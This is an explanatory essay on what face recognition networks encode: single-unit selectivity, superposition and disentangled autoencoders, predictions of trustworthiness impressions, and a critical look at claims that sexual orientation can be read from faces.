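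Half of the photographs used to fit the classifiers and choose the units showed the attribute, so always answering "no" would have scored 50% at that stage. The chosen units therefore did better than a constant answer. But a unit can still get a high test score while missing many hats. If 5% of the test photographs show hats, a unit that misses 40% of them and wrongly detects a hat in 2% of the others scores 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.98 = 96.1%. The result for sex is more convincing because both labels are common.

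### Weak units that add up

The best-known evidence for the opposite view comes from Alice O'Toole's group. In *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020) studied the 512-number embedding of a 101-layer network, using a test set of 22,248 photographs of 3,531 people. They published a revised version in a journal as *Closing the gap between single-unit and neural population codes* (2021).

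Differences between people accounted for an average of 69.1% of the variance in each unit's responses (r²), with every unit between 65.7% and 76.1%. The large number of people inflates these figures. A label with 3,531 values would account for about 16% of the variance in that many photographs even if the responses were random. Correcting for this lowers the average to about 63%, but identity still accounts for most of the variance in every unit.

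The units also provide largely different information about identity, so a small number of them can identify people fairly accurately. Parde and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that two photographs of one person get a higher similarity score than two photographs of different people, so guessing would score 0.5. Accuracy was close to 1 with all 512 units, 0.95 with 16 units chosen at random, and 0.72 with only two.

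The sex label explained 0.45% of a unit's variance on average and 4.1% at most, but a linear classifier using all the units identified sex correctly in 91.1% of photographs of people it had not been fitted on. Always answering "male" would have been correct for 57%. Viewpoint explained 0.2% of a unit's variance on average, but all the units together predicted the angle of the head to within 7.35 degrees.

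A short calculation shows how such weak units can give such an accurate answer. Assume that there are as many men as women, and that a unit's responses follow a normal curve for each sex, with the same spread σ but different averages. Let z be half the gap between the two averages, divided by σ. Then

r² = z² / (z² + 1), so z = √( r² / (1 − r²) )

The best rule puts a threshold halfway between the averages. It is right with probability Φ(z), the share of a normal curve below a point z standard deviations above its mean. The best unit has r² = 0.041, which gives z = 0.207 and an accuracy of 58%. An average unit has r² = 0.0045, which gives z = 0.067 and an accuracy of 53%.

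Adding up the responses of n average units, after reversing the sign of any that respond more to women, makes the gap between the sexes n times as large. If the units' other variation is uncorrelated, some of it cancels, so the spread becomes only √n times as large. The gap divided by the spread therefore rises from z to z√n.

| Average units combined | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53% |
| 16 | 61% |
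| 64 | 70% |
| 128 | 78% |
| 256 | 86% |
| 512 | 94% |

The last figure is close to the observed 91.1%, and accuracy did decline steadily as Parde and colleagues removed units.

The assumption that the units are uncorrelated is very important here. Suppose that, after the sign reversals, every pair of units has a correlation ρ among people of the same sex. The combined value is then

z √( n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) )

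Even when ρ is only 0.01, 512 units reach just 73%. Adding more units hardly helps because the variation they share never cancels, so an unlimited number would reach only 75%.

Correlation between units can also help identify an attribute. For example, unit A might respond to sex plus some irrelevant variation, and unit B only to that same variation. B alone carries no information about sex, but subtracting it from A leaves only the response to sex. A linear classifier can learn such subtractions, whereas adding up the units does not remove the irrelevant variation.

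In the network that Parde and colleagues studied, the correlations between units centred on zero, and 95% were below 0.17 in absolute value. Correlations of that size could greatly reduce or increase the accuracy of the combined units, depending on which units they link. The close match between 94% and 91.1% is therefore partly luck and isn't evidence that the units are independent. The calculation does show that hundreds of units can together classify sex accurately even when none is much use alone.

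Parde and colleagues also applied principal component analysis to the embeddings. Information about identity was mainly in the first 150 or so components. Information about sex was mainly in components 150 to 200, with some in the first ten, and information about viewpoint was in components beyond 200. This order is roughly the reverse of that in the autoassociators of the 1990s, because training on identity makes differences between people the largest source of variation. Sex can still be read from components that explain less variance because little else varies there to obscure it.

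Each of the 512 units overlapped about equally with the components for identity, sex and viewpoint. In this network, the three kinds of information lie along different directions, but every unit mixes them.

### Do the findings conflict?

The studies report different measures, but the formula for r² converts them to the same scale. Under the same assumptions, a unit that classifies sex with 96.2% accuracy has z = 1.77, so sex accounts for about 76% of its variance. The highest figure in Parde and colleagues' network was 4.1%. The assumptions are rough, but they cannot explain a difference that large.

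The choice of layer probably explains much of the difference between Parde's result and that of Diniz and Schwartz, who looked for the best unit anywhere in the network. A single convolutional layer can contain more than 800,000 values, so they had far more candidates than the 512 in an embedding. The eight best units in the middle layers predicted most attributes about as well as the whole layer, but those in the first and last layers usually did much worse. Diniz and Schwartz suggest that units in the first layers respond to too little of the face, and that those in the last layers specialise in identification, which spreads attributes over many units. That agrees with what Parde and colleagues found in the embedding.

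A unit in a middle layer also responds to a particular region of the image. If the faces are all in the same position, a unit that covers the bridge of the nose is well suited to detecting glasses. Later layers combine information from the whole image, so they may not have a unit that responds only to that region.

The layer's position in the network cannot alone explain why DeepID2+ has selective units, because Sun and colleagues also studied a top hidden layer, which had 512 units. The two networks differ in many other ways. DeepID2+ has four convolutional layers and learned from photographs of 12,000 people, while Parde's network has 101 layers and learned from photographs of 58,020. The studies also used different training losses and test photographs.

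Another possible cause is how the activations are handled at the end of the layer. Rotating every embedding in the same way leaves their cosine similarities unchanged, and if the output weights rotate too, the training loss also stays the same, so it doesn't favour one set of axes over another. Parde and colleagues argue that a network is therefore extremely unlikely to end up with units that have a describable meaning.

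A ReLU removes this freedom because it sets each unit's negative values to zero, and most rotations of its output would contain negative values. About half of the activations in the top layer of DeepID2+ are at or near zero, as expected from a ReLU. Many later face networks do not apply a ReLU at the embedding. If Parde's network is one of these, its axes would be arbitrary in this sense, unlike those of DeepID2+.

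Zhou and Klindt (2026) proved a related result in *Complete or Sparse* for an idealised classifier whose inputs are generated by a set of hidden factors. If the layer has enough units, the best possible code contains the factors that matter for the labels, but usually mixes them together. Each unit encodes exactly one factor if activations cannot be negative, training favours small activations, and there are exactly as many units as factors. The proof also needs assumptions about how the factors are distributed, which real photographs are unlikely to satisfy exactly. Still, the result explains why a ReLU, which prevents negative activations, could make individual units more meaningful.

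A useful control would compare the best unit with the best of many random directions in the same layer. If the best random direction did as well, the unit would not be special. Diniz and Schwartz cite earlier work in which people found meaningful patterns in a network's responses even along random directions, so there is a real risk of over-interpreting a unit.

Selectivity for identity can mislead in the same way. In *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) found a subset of units selective for individual people, and these units also helped to distinguish new faces. Parde and colleagues imagine a neuroscientist recording from their network one unit at a time. Most units would seem tuned to particular people, because some faces activate them strongly. But low activations also help to tell people apart, and every unit contributes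 to this across the whole set of faces. The neuroscientist would find no unit tuned to sex or viewpoint, and might wrongly conclude that the network had discarded both.

### More features than units

A network may also use superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. The features' directions cannot then all be at right angles, so the features interfere with one another. Superposition works only if few features are present at the same time.

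Two units can hold three features in this way. Give hats, glasses and beards each a direction of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart:

hat = (1, 0), glasses = (−0.5, 0.87), beard = (−0.5, −0.87)

The reading for a feature is the dot product of the activation vector and that feature's direction, with negative results set to zero. A face with only a hat gives 1 for the hat and −0.5 for both glasses and beard, which become zero, so the reading is perfect. A face with a hat and glasses gives 0.5 for each of these and zero for the beard, which is the right pair of features at half strength. But a face with all three has the activation vector (0, 0), the same as a face with none.

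Neither unit here stands for a single feature. The first unit responds to all three features, and the second is high for glasses and low for beards. No choice of axes can give each feature its own axis, because there are more features than axes. By contrast, in the mixing that Parde and colleagues describe, a suitable rotation could give identity, sex and viewpoint largely separate sets of axes. They call the codes "superimposed", but their results do not require more features than units.

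Larger layers can represent many more features. Two random directions in a space of 512 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04, positive or negative. If 20 features with random directions are present at full strength, together they typically shift the reading of another feature by about 0.2, which is small enough that we can still tell whether that feature is present. With 200 features, the shift is about 0.6, and many readings would be wrong.

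Superposition therefore works well for features that most faces lack, such as hats, scars or eyepatches. It works less well for age or head angle, because every photographed face has both, so they would always interfere.

If only a few features are present in each image, a method that searches for the smallest set that could have produced an activation vector may be able to separate them. This is why researchers use sparse autoencoders. Zhou and Klindt proved that such recovery is possible if no two small sets of features can produce the same activations. In their simulations, features recovered by an unsupervised method had an average correlation of about 0.86 with the true ones when only one was present at a time. The match became clearly worse as more were present together.

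In all 12 comparisons between image networks, units that seem to respond to one thing were more likely to have a counterpart in the other network. For neurons recorded from two monkeys, the corresponding correlations were only 0.158 and 0.135, and neither was statistically significant.

### Training for one factor per unit

Instead of searching a finished network for meaningful units, one can choose a training objective that encourages them. Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, used a β-VAE, an autoencoder whose hidden units are deliberately noisy. For each image, the encoder gives every hidden unit i an average value μᵢ and a spread σᵢ. The decoder receives a random value drawn from that range and tries to reconstruct the image. Training minimises

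reconstruction error + β Σ ½ ( μᵢ² + σᵢ² − ln σᵢ² − 1 )

The second term is zero for a unit that is pure noise, with an average of 0 and a spread of 1 for every image. A unit that carries information about the image has to depart from these values, and β sets how heavily that is penalized. When β is high, the network keeps only the units that improve the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty.

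This also discourages mixing factors within a unit. Hair length may change thousands of pixels, so the network needs to encode it precisely, while a slight smile changes few pixels and can be encoded roughly. If two units each carried a mixture of both, each would need high precision to convey hair length, and the network would be penalized for that precision twice. The penalty is smaller when each factor has its own unit. An ordinary autoencoder has no such penalty, which is why EMPATH could mix its components freely.

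Higgins and colleagues trained β-VAEs on 2,100 photographs of faces. They compared the hidden units with 159 neurons in a face-selective area of the monkey brain, recorded while the animals looked at the same photographs. They predicted each neuron's firing from a weighted sum of hidden units, using a method that gives weight to only a few units, and measured how much of the weight fell on a single unit. For example, one neuron matched a unit for sex, and another matched a unit for smiling.

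The β-VAE scored higher on this measure than a face recognition network, ordinary autoencoders, principal components and a hand-built face model. Its scores did not differ significantly from those obtained by comparing small groups of real neurons with the whole set. Across 400 β-VAEs, the better a network separated its factors, the more closely its units matched single neurons (correlation 0.96).

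The most informative test used artificial neurons, each a weighted sum of the real ones. If each real neuron's response were already an arbitrary mixture, as Parde and colleagues think it may be in the brain's higher visual areas, further mixing should barely change the match with the β-VAE. Instead, the match became much worse. This is good evidence that individual neurons in this area have preferred axes, at least for the faces shown.

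However, the score measures how concentrated the weights are, not how accurately they predict a neuron's firing. People also found many units hard to name. When 300 raters chose from 17 descriptions, an average of 32% picked the most popular one for each unit, compared with 12% expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 11% to 71%.

Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2020) report in a preprint of the study, *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal neurons*, that the decoder could reconstruct faces it had not been trained on, using the activity of as few as 12 neurons. The reconstructions looked more recognisable than those from two other autoencoders that used twice as many neurons.

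In *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing network*, Soulos and Isik (2024) trained a related network with 24 hidden units on CelebA. They varied one unit at a time, inspected the resulting faces, and agreed on a label for 16 units, including one for gender appearance, one for smiling and several for hair. For the other eight, they saw several things change at once or nothing they could name, even though the training objective was designed to separate factors.

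Soulos and Isik then used a weighted sum of the units to predict human brain scans. In two face-selective regions, the network predicted the scans about as well as a similar network trained without the pressure to separate factors. This is unsurprising because a weighted sum can undo any linear mixing of the units. To find out whether a brain area or network layer has one unit per factor, researchers therefore have to compare individual units, as Higgins and colleagues did.

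## What does it mean that a network can predict how trustworthy a face looks?

A network that accurately predicts trustworthiness ratings is predicting how viewers react to a face. Its accuracy is not evidence of whether the person shown is honest. In *Interpretation of Appearance*, Wolffhechel, Fagertun and colleagues (2014) predicted first impressions from facial features more reliably than self-reported personality.

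### How an impression becomes a number

Researchers usually ask a group of people to rate each face on a scale, then average the answers. The average can be very stable even when individuals disagree a lot. If the ratings of any two people correlate at r, the averages of two separate groups of k people correlate at

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.29 and 22 raters in each group, R is 0.90. Averaging the ratings cancels most of the individual differences, such as personal taste or a careless answer, and keeps what the raters have in common.

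How much viewers agree about a face depends on what they are judging. Lewenberg, Bachrach and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting Personal Traits from Facial Images using Convolutional Neural Networks*, had three people label each of about 10,000 celebrity photographs. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees. Kappa was 0.96 for gender, 0.29 for "attractive" and 0.17 for "humorous". A model fitted to average ratings learns only the part of an impression that viewers share, so it cannot predict how one particular viewer will react.

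### Valence and dominance

Much of the later work builds on a model that Oosterhof and Todorov proposed in *The functional basis of face evaluation* (2008). They asked 55 people to describe emotionally neutral faces in their own words, and sorted most of the 1,100 or so descriptions into 14 traits. They added dominance, then had 327 people rate the same faces, with an average of about 22 people per trait. They dropped two traits on which the raters hardly agreed. For the other 13, the average ratings had a reliability above 0.90.

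Principal component analysis of these averages gave two main components. The first, which Oosterhof and Todorov called valence, accounted for 63.3% of the variance and separated positive traits, such as attractive and responsible, from negative ones, such as aggressive. The second accounted for 18.3%, and ratings of dominance, aggressiveness and confidence contributed most to it. When they repeated the analysis without the ratings of trustworthiness and dominance, trustworthiness still correlated at 0.92 with the first component, and dominance at 0.87 with the second. Ratings of trustworthiness are therefore close to a general judgement of whether a face makes a good impression, and a network can predict them without having learned anything specific to trust.

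To find out which features produce these impressions, Oosterhof and Todorov used a computer model, based on 3D laser scans, that describes the shape of a face with 50 numbers. They generated 300 random neutral faces, collected ratings, and calculated which direction in the 50-dimensional space changed each rating most. When they moved faces far along the trustworthiness direction, the untrustworthy ones looked angry and the trustworthy ones looked happy, although all the rated faces had been neutral. Along the dominance direction, faces went from feminine and babyish to masculine and mature. Oosterhof and Todorov concluded that people overgeneralise, treating a face that merely resembles an angry one as a sign of bad intentions, and a masculine, mature face as a sign of physical strength.

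Combining these two directions could also produce other impressions. A direction halfway between "dominant" and "untrustworthy" was nearly identical to one fitted to ratings of how threatening the faces looked. A linear probe could therefore predict threat ratings from a code that represented only valence and dominance.

The set of dimensions varies between studies. Earlier studies of Western viewers had found a third dimension, youthful-attractiveness. In *Modelling Chinese and British Perceivers' Facial First Impressions Using a Data-Driven Approach*, Sutherland, Liu and colleagues (2016) found approachability and youthful-attractiveness among both Chinese and British viewers, but only some evidence for a third dimension, capability. In *The cultural learning account of first impressions*, Cook, Eggleston and Over (2022) offer a rival to the evolutionary explanation, tracing the links between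 faces and traits to what people learn from their culture.

### Impressions in an identity-trained network

Parde, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Social Trait Information in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Trained for Face Identification*, asked whether a network trained only to identify people also retains the information viewers use to form impressions. They chose 280 photographs of 192 white people with neutral expressions. Between 19 and 23 people, mostly students, rated each photograph on 18 traits from or related to the Big Five, a standard scheme for describing personality. The raters marked each trait as "applies perfectly", "applies somewhat" or "does not apply".

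Some traits received almost the same ratings, so the researchers averaged those that correlated above 0.80, which left 11. "Trustworthy" was not among the traits rated. The closest terms, "trusting" and "reliable", were combined with "sympathetic", "softhearted" and "helpful" into a trait called "warm". Each photograph then had 11 scores, which showed how far its ratings were above or below the average for each trait.

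The network learned from 494,414 photographs of 10,575 people and represented each face by 512 numbers. Parde and colleagues fitted a linear model, in effect one linear probe for each trait. They predicted the traits for one photograph at a time, leaving all photographs of that person out of the fitting so that the model could not succeed by recognising them.

The predicted and human profiles had an average cosine similarity of 0.353. When the researchers shuffled the ratings among the photographs 1,000 times and refitted the model, the average was 0.078, and no shuffle reached 0.353. The model also predicted each of the 11 traits better than chance and did best on impulsive, anxious and warm. The embedding therefore contains information about impressions that a linear model can extract, although the predictions are rough.

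The ratings suggest why training on identity preserves this information. The rating profiles of two photographs of the same person correlated at 0.56, compared with 0.13 for photographs of different people, even though different raters had judged the two photographs. Under these controlled conditions, the impression a face makes is fairly constant for each person and differs between people, so encoding the features behind it can lower the identity loss. These features, such as the width of the eyes or the thickness of the lips, help to distinguish people and also influence viewers' impressions, so the network can preserve the information without representing warmth as such.

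### Did removing features really improve the prediction?

Parde and colleagues then ranked the 512 features by the size of their weights in the regression and removed the lowest-ranked ones in steps until the predictions began to worsen. Removing 27.5% of the features raised the average cosine from 0.353 to 0.533. They concluded that some of the embedding's features carry more information about impressions than others.

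The higher figure is probably inflated. The paper describes no separate ranking of features for each person left out, and the prediction score itself determined when feature selection stopped. If the ranking used all 280 photographs, the ratings of the supposedly unseen faces helped choose the features, so the selected features are partly those that happen to fit these faces.

An example with pure noise shows how large the effect can be. Suppose we have 512 columns of random numbers for 280 photographs and one random rating per photograph, and we predict the ratings by weighting each column by its covariance with them. Predictions for photographs left out of the fitting should correlate with the ratings at about zero. But if we first rank the columns on all 280 photographs and discard the weakest 27.5%, the correlation is about 0.34. If the ranking combines the weights for 11 unrelated traits,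 the correlation is about 0.19. The real traits are related to one another, so they fall somewhere between these two cases.

Parde and colleagues reported a gain of 0.18. Their regression weights the features differently from this simple rule, so we can't use the example to correct their figure, but it shows that selection alone can produce a gain of that size. They also compared 0.533 with the original chance level of 0.078. A fair comparison would repeat the ranking and removal on every shuffled set of ratings.

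The regression itself is another reason for caution, because it had more features than photographs. In such cases, many different sets of weights fit the known ratings perfectly, and most of them predict new faces badly. The usual remedy is ridge regression, which penalises large weights by minimising

Σ (y − w · h − b)² + λ|w|²

Here y is the rating, h is the embedding, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Keles, Lin and Adolphs (2021), in *A Cautionary Note on Predicting Social Judgments from Faces*, tried both methods on 183 faces, using 128 features from another identity-trained network. The average correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.24 without the penalty and 0.55 with it. The regression Parde and colleagues describe has no such penalty, so removing features may have helped partly by reducing overfitting. The original 0.353 is the more reliable figure, and it might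 well have been higher with a penalty.

### Are these features social?

*Learning to see people like people* (Song, Atalla and colleagues, 2017) tested a wider range of impressions and networks. It used 2,222 photographs that varied in expression, sex, age and ethnicity. Fifteen people rated each photograph on 40 scales, such as trustworthy, untrustworthy, kind and mean. The study compared features from six networks, three trained on faces and three on general objects, using ridge regression to predict the average ratings from them.

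The features that best predicted impressions came from a late convolutional layer of VGG16, a network trained to sort photographs into categories such as animals and household objects. The three face networks did worse on most impressions. Two of them had learned to identify people, and the third to locate points on the face such as the corners of the eyes. Nothing in VGG16's training rewarded it for representing how people react to a face. General information about shapes and textures can be enough to predict an impression, so a successful prediction does not show that a network has "social" features.

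Measurements of the face did almost as well. Song and colleagues located 68 landmarks on each face, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and calculated the distances and slopes between them. They also included some measures of skin and proportion. The table gives some of their correlations and an estimate of the highest correlation any model could reach.

| Impression | Two groups of raters | Face measurements | Object network | Estimated ceiling |
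|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Attractive | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Aggressive | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Trustworthy | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Intelligent | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.55 |

The network seems to beat the human raters on most rows, but the columns measure different things. To get the human figure, Song and colleagues split the 15 raters into groups of seven and eight and correlated the two averages, both of which are noisy. The network's predictions were compared with the less noisy average of all 15. If two half-groups correlate at r, a perfect prediction of the shared opinion would correlate with the full average at

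√( 2r / (1 + r) )

For trustworthiness this is 0.87, well above the network's 0.73. By this estimate, the network accounted for about 70% of the explainable variance.

The measurements and the network predicted "trustworthy" about equally well, which suggests that expression plays a part. The landmarks directly record how a smile moves the corners of the mouth, and the measurements did as well as the network or slightly better on "happy", "friendly" and "cold". The network had a clear advantage on "intelligent" and "attractive", where expression probably matters less. Song and colleagues did not hold expression constant, so some of the success on "trustworthy" may come from detecting smiles.

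This could also help explain why their two identity-trained networks did worse than VGG16. Training on identity tends to discard what changes between photographs of the same person, and smiling is harder to predict from face embeddings than sex or glasses. Song and colleagues made the related guess that face recognition networks learn what distinguishes individuals, while impressions depend on features that different people's faces share.

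### Do the predictions work on new faces and new viewers?

Parde and Song each fitted and tested their models within one collection of photographs. Keles and colleagues fitted theirs to 183 portraits of white people with neutral expressions, then tested them on other collections rated by different people. The test collections included studio portraits, Oosterhof and Todorov's 300 computer-generated faces, and everyday photographs from Facebook accounts. Keles and colleagues compared features from an identity-trained network, features from VGG16, and 30 facial measurements.

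The average correlation with the new ratings was 0.55 for the identity-trained network, 0.43 for VGG16 and 0.38 for the measurements. This reverses the order that Song and colleagues found. Expression may partly explain the difference, since all the faces used for fitting and most of the test faces were neutral. The identity-trained network kept its advantage when the researchers reduced its features to 30, so the advantage did not depend on its larger number of features. A second identity-trained network gave similar results.

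Some models transfer less well. In *Tracking historical changes in perceived trustworthiness in Western Europe*, predictions from a model fitted to computer-made faces correlated with ratings of 768 photographs of real faces at only 0.22 for trustworthiness and 0.16 for dominance.

Keles and colleagues tested how much the photograph itself matters by removing the colour or the hair from a set of portraits, or equalising the brightness of the faces, without refitting the models. They kept the original ratings as the target because they assumed these changes would hardly affect viewers' impressions. The average correlation between predicted and original ratings fell by 0.28 for VGG16 but by only 0.05 for the identity-trained network. Both networks explained nearly the same share of the variation in ratings of the unaltered portraits, but the identity-trained network used features that depended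 much less on the style of the image.

A model that predicts ratings of new faces may still not be specific to the trait it was fitted to. A model fitted to ratings of "feminine" also predicted ratings of "aggressive", "competent" and "criminal". In one collection, the model for "trustworthy" predicted ratings of "feminine" and "criminal" better than it predicted ratings of "trustworthy". Someone who used it to measure perceived trustworthiness might largely be measuring perceived femininity.

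Keles and colleagues traced these overlaps with semi-partial correlation, which removes from one model's predictions everything that another model's predictions can account for. If X is the human rating, Y the predictions under study and Z the predictions to remove, the remaining correlation is

(r_XY − r_XZ r_YZ) / √(1 − r_YZ²)

Suppose predictions of "feminine" correlate at −0.5 with ratings of "criminal", predictions of "trustworthy" correlate at −0.6 with those ratings, and the two sets of predictions correlate at 0.7 with each other. If we remove from the "feminine" predictions the variation they share with the "trustworthy" predictions, their correlation with the "criminal" ratings shrinks from −0.5 to −0.11.

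The impression that accounted for most of the overlap varied between collections of faces. It was trustworthiness in portraits taken for research, attractiveness in social media pictures, and masculinity or femininity in the computer-generated faces and in a collection designed to vary in personality. The direction fitted for an impression can therefore mean different things in different collections.

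### A million ratings

In *Deep models of superficial face judgments*, Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues (2022) concentrated instead on the ratings, collecting 1,020,000 judgements of 1,004 realistic synthetic faces, with at least 30 raters for each face on each of 34 scales. The faces came from StyleGAN2, an image generator trained on 70,000 photographs, which turns a list of 512 numbers into a picture. This many ratings let them predict each face's average rating on each scale from a weighted sum of its 512 numbers. They did not use an identity-trained network, so the study cannot show what such a network encodes.

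For most scales, the model explained between half and four fifths of the variance in ratings of faces it had not been fitted to. Predictions kept improving as the researchers added faces, up to the full 1,000, for every scale except feminine or masculine. Parde and colleagues used 280 photographs and Keles and colleagues used 183, so their results may underestimate how well a linear model can predict ratings.

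The ratings also showed how much the correlations between impressions depend on which faces are rated. Trustworthiness and dominance correlated at −0.81, whereas Oosterhof and Todorov had found −0.17 with their computer-generated faces. The synthetic faces included children, but restricting the age range showed that the children's presence did not explain this difference. It did partly explain another surprising result, that ratings of smartness were almost unrelated to ratings of attractiveness.

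The generator can turn any list of numbers into a picture, so Peterson and colleagues could test their directions on viewers. They took a face's code z and an impression's fitted weights w, and generated new pictures from z + βw for different values of β. In 20 experiments with about 1,000 people, they varied synthetic and real faces along ten such directions. Viewers' ratings rose as intended in every experiment except the one meant to make real faces look more familiar.

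The experiments show that moving along a direction changes the impression, but not which of the accompanying changes is responsible. Making a face look more trustworthy altered its gaze, smile, shape and femininity together. Making it look smarter sometimes added glasses. The researchers could partly separate two impressions by removing from one direction s the component that lies along another direction t:

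s − t (s · t) / |t|²

Moving a face along the resulting direction doesn't change its predicted score for t. Viewers may still judge t differently, because the score is only a linear approximation to their judgements. The directions also reflect the stereotypes that a mostly white American group of raters held about a set of generated faces with too few Black faces.

### Structure, expression, stereotype or photograph

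A successful prediction could come from lasting facial structure, an expression or a resemblance to one, stereotypes about sex and age, or how the photograph was taken. The studies rule out different explanations.

| Study | Held constant or tested | Left free to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Oosterhof and Todorov, computer-generated faces | Neutral expression; changes in shape only | Masculinity, maturity, resemblance to expressions |
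| Parde and colleagues | Race, neutral expression, image conditions | Sex, age, resemblance to expressions |
| Song and colleagues | None of these | Expression, sex, age, ethnicity, image conditions |
| Keles and colleagues | Race; neutral expression and frontal pose in fitting; effects of colour, hair and brightness; overlap with perceived femininity | Actual sex and age, resemblance to expressions |
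| Peterson and colleagues | Whether the photograph looked as if taken outdoors, which was nearly unrelated to the impressions | Expression, sex, age, ethnicity, accessories |

Image conditions are unlikely to explain most of the result for identity-trained networks. Parde and colleagues kept these conditions constant, and the predictions Keles and colleagues made from such a network still held when colour, hair and brightness were changed.

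Expression is harder to exclude. Neutral photographs remove smiles, but a person with low brows can look slightly angry at rest. *The Expressive Triad* reports that people judge neutral faces partly by their resemblance to emotional expressions in shape, colour and texture. Low brows are also part of a person's lasting facial structure and help a network identify them. In neutral faces, the same feature is therefore often both part of the facial structure and a resemblance to an expression, and a probe cannot distinguish the two.

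Stereotypes about sex remain a serious alternative explanation. About 73% of the photographs that Parde and colleagues used showed women, and a linear probe can accurately predict sex from embeddings of this kind. If viewers rated women 0.6 standard deviations warmer than men on average, a model that used only the sex of each face would predict warmth with a correlation of 0.26. The raters saw men and women in separate sets, which may have encouraged them to compare faces within each sex, but the average ratings could still have differed. Age raises the same problem, since viewers associate youthful features with particular traits.

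Fitting and testing the model only on women would remove differences between the sexes, and using only faces from a narrow age range would remove differences in age. Parde and colleagues had enough photographs of women for a first attempt (204 of 280). The model's predictions could still depend on how feminine or young each woman looked, so a stricter test would also match the faces on ratings of femininity and apparent age.

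## Can sexual orientation or politics be read from a face, and what is the network reading?

Unlike impressions of trustworthiness, sexual orientation and political views are facts that the people in the photographs report about themselves. If a network predicts these facts better than chance for people it wasn't trained on, the photographs must contain some information about those people, not just about how viewers react to them.

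The information doesn't have to come from the shape of the face, though. A profile picture also shows the person's haircut, glasses and smile, and it is affected by how high they held the phone and how the website processed the file. A linear probe gives weight to anything in the embedding that correlates with the label.

### Dating profiles and an off-the-shelf network

In the best-known study, Wang and Kosinski (2018) reported that a neural network could judge sexual orientation from photographs of faces better than people can. They collected 35,326 photographs of white Americans from public dating profiles. They ran the photographs through VGG-Face, a network that other researchers had trained to recognise celebrities, and compressed each embedding to a shorter list of numbers. They then fitted separate logistic regressions for men and women. A logistic regression is a linear probe that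 passes a weighted sum through a sigmoid to give a probability.

Wang and Kosinski measured accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen gay person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen straight person. Guessing gives 50%. With one photograph per person, the AUC was 81% for men and 71% for women. With five, it was 91% and 83%. Human judges who saw the same kind of photographs reached 61% for men and 54% for women.

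Combining several photographs of the same person cancels out features that differ between pictures and keeps those that recur. Bone structure recurs, but so do a beard, glasses and a habit of holding the phone low, so the improvement in accuracy doesn't favour bone structure over these other explanations.

Wang and Kosinski favoured a biological explanation. In their composite pictures, gay men had narrower jaws, longer noses and larger foreheads than straight men, while lesbians had larger jaws and smaller foreheads than straight women. They linked these differences to the prenatal hormone theory, which holds that exposure to androgens in the womb influences both the face and later sexual orientation. The Conversation's *Gay-identifying AI tells us more about stereotypes than the origins of sexuality* quotes them as claiming "strong support" for the theory. But in *Author Note*, a reply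 to critics that they last updated in 2022, they write that the findings are consistent with the theory but do not prove it, and that they did not design the study to investigate the origins of sexual orientation.

Their best evidence that face shape plays a role comes from a second classifier, which received only the positions of points on the face. The outline of the face alone gave an AUC of 75% for men and 63% for women, and few people can change the shape of their jaw by grooming.

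### What 91% means when the trait is rare

An AUC measures how often a classifier gives the higher score to the gay person in a pair where the other person is straight, but in most groups fewer than half the people are gay. Kosinski and Wang give the example of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay. Calling every man straight would be right 93% of the time but would identify none of the gay men. Their classifier, with an AUC of 91%, gave its 100 highest scores to a group that included 47 gay men, compared with seven expected in a random 100. Nine of the ten men with the highest scores were gay.

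The results are worse for anyone who wants a yes or no about every man. Suppose the scores of gay and straight men follow normal curves with the same spread, and the averages are d spreads apart. Then

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal curve below z. A threshold halfway between the averages classifies a share Φ(d/2) of each group correctly. For an AUC of 91%, d is 1.90 and that share is 83%. For an AUC of 81%, d is 1.24 and the share is 73%.

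| Among 1,000 men, 70 of them gay | One photograph | Five photographs |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 81% | 91% |
| Gay men labelled gay | 51 | 58 |
| Straight men labelled gay | 249 | 160 |
| Share of those labelled gay who are gay | 17% | 27% |

Even with five photographs, nearly three quarters of the men labelled gay would be straight, because there are far more straight men to misclassify. *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement* (Gelman, Mattson and Simpson, 2018) criticises the classifier on these grounds and suggests adding a third answer for uncertain cases. Kosinski and Wang reply that a list with seven times the usual share of gay men is still dangerous in a country that punishes homosexuality. Both points are right, because the score is poor evidence about any one man, but someone hunting for suspects may not care about the mistakes.

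### Glasses, make-up and the height of the camera

Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell examined the same composites in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* and noticed more superficial differences. The average straight woman seemed to wear eyeshadow, while the average lesbian did not. Glasses were visible on both gay composites but on neither straight one.

They then asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions, including several about appearance and habits. Men attracted only to women were 35% more likely to have a beard, goatee or moustache than men attracted to men, and 75% more likely among those under 31. The difference disappeared among men in their 40s. Wang and Kosinski had suggested that lower exposure to androgens might explain the fainter beards in their gay composite, but because the difference depends on age, fashion seems a more likely explanation.

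The survey answers also predicted women's sexual orientation almost as well as the network did. Given one lesbian and one straight woman, guessing that the one who wears eyeshadow is straight, and tossing a coin if their answers were the same, was right 63% of the time. A linear classifier using seven questions, about make-up, eyeshadow, lipstick, long hair, short hair, liking one's looks in glasses and working outdoors, reached 70%, compared with the network's 71% from one photograph. Guessing from height, a physical trait that differed between the groups, was right only 51% of the time.

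So presentation can be informative enough to match the network's score for women, though this doesn't show that the network relied on it. The essay gives no comparable figure for men, for whom the network scored ten percentage points higher than for women.

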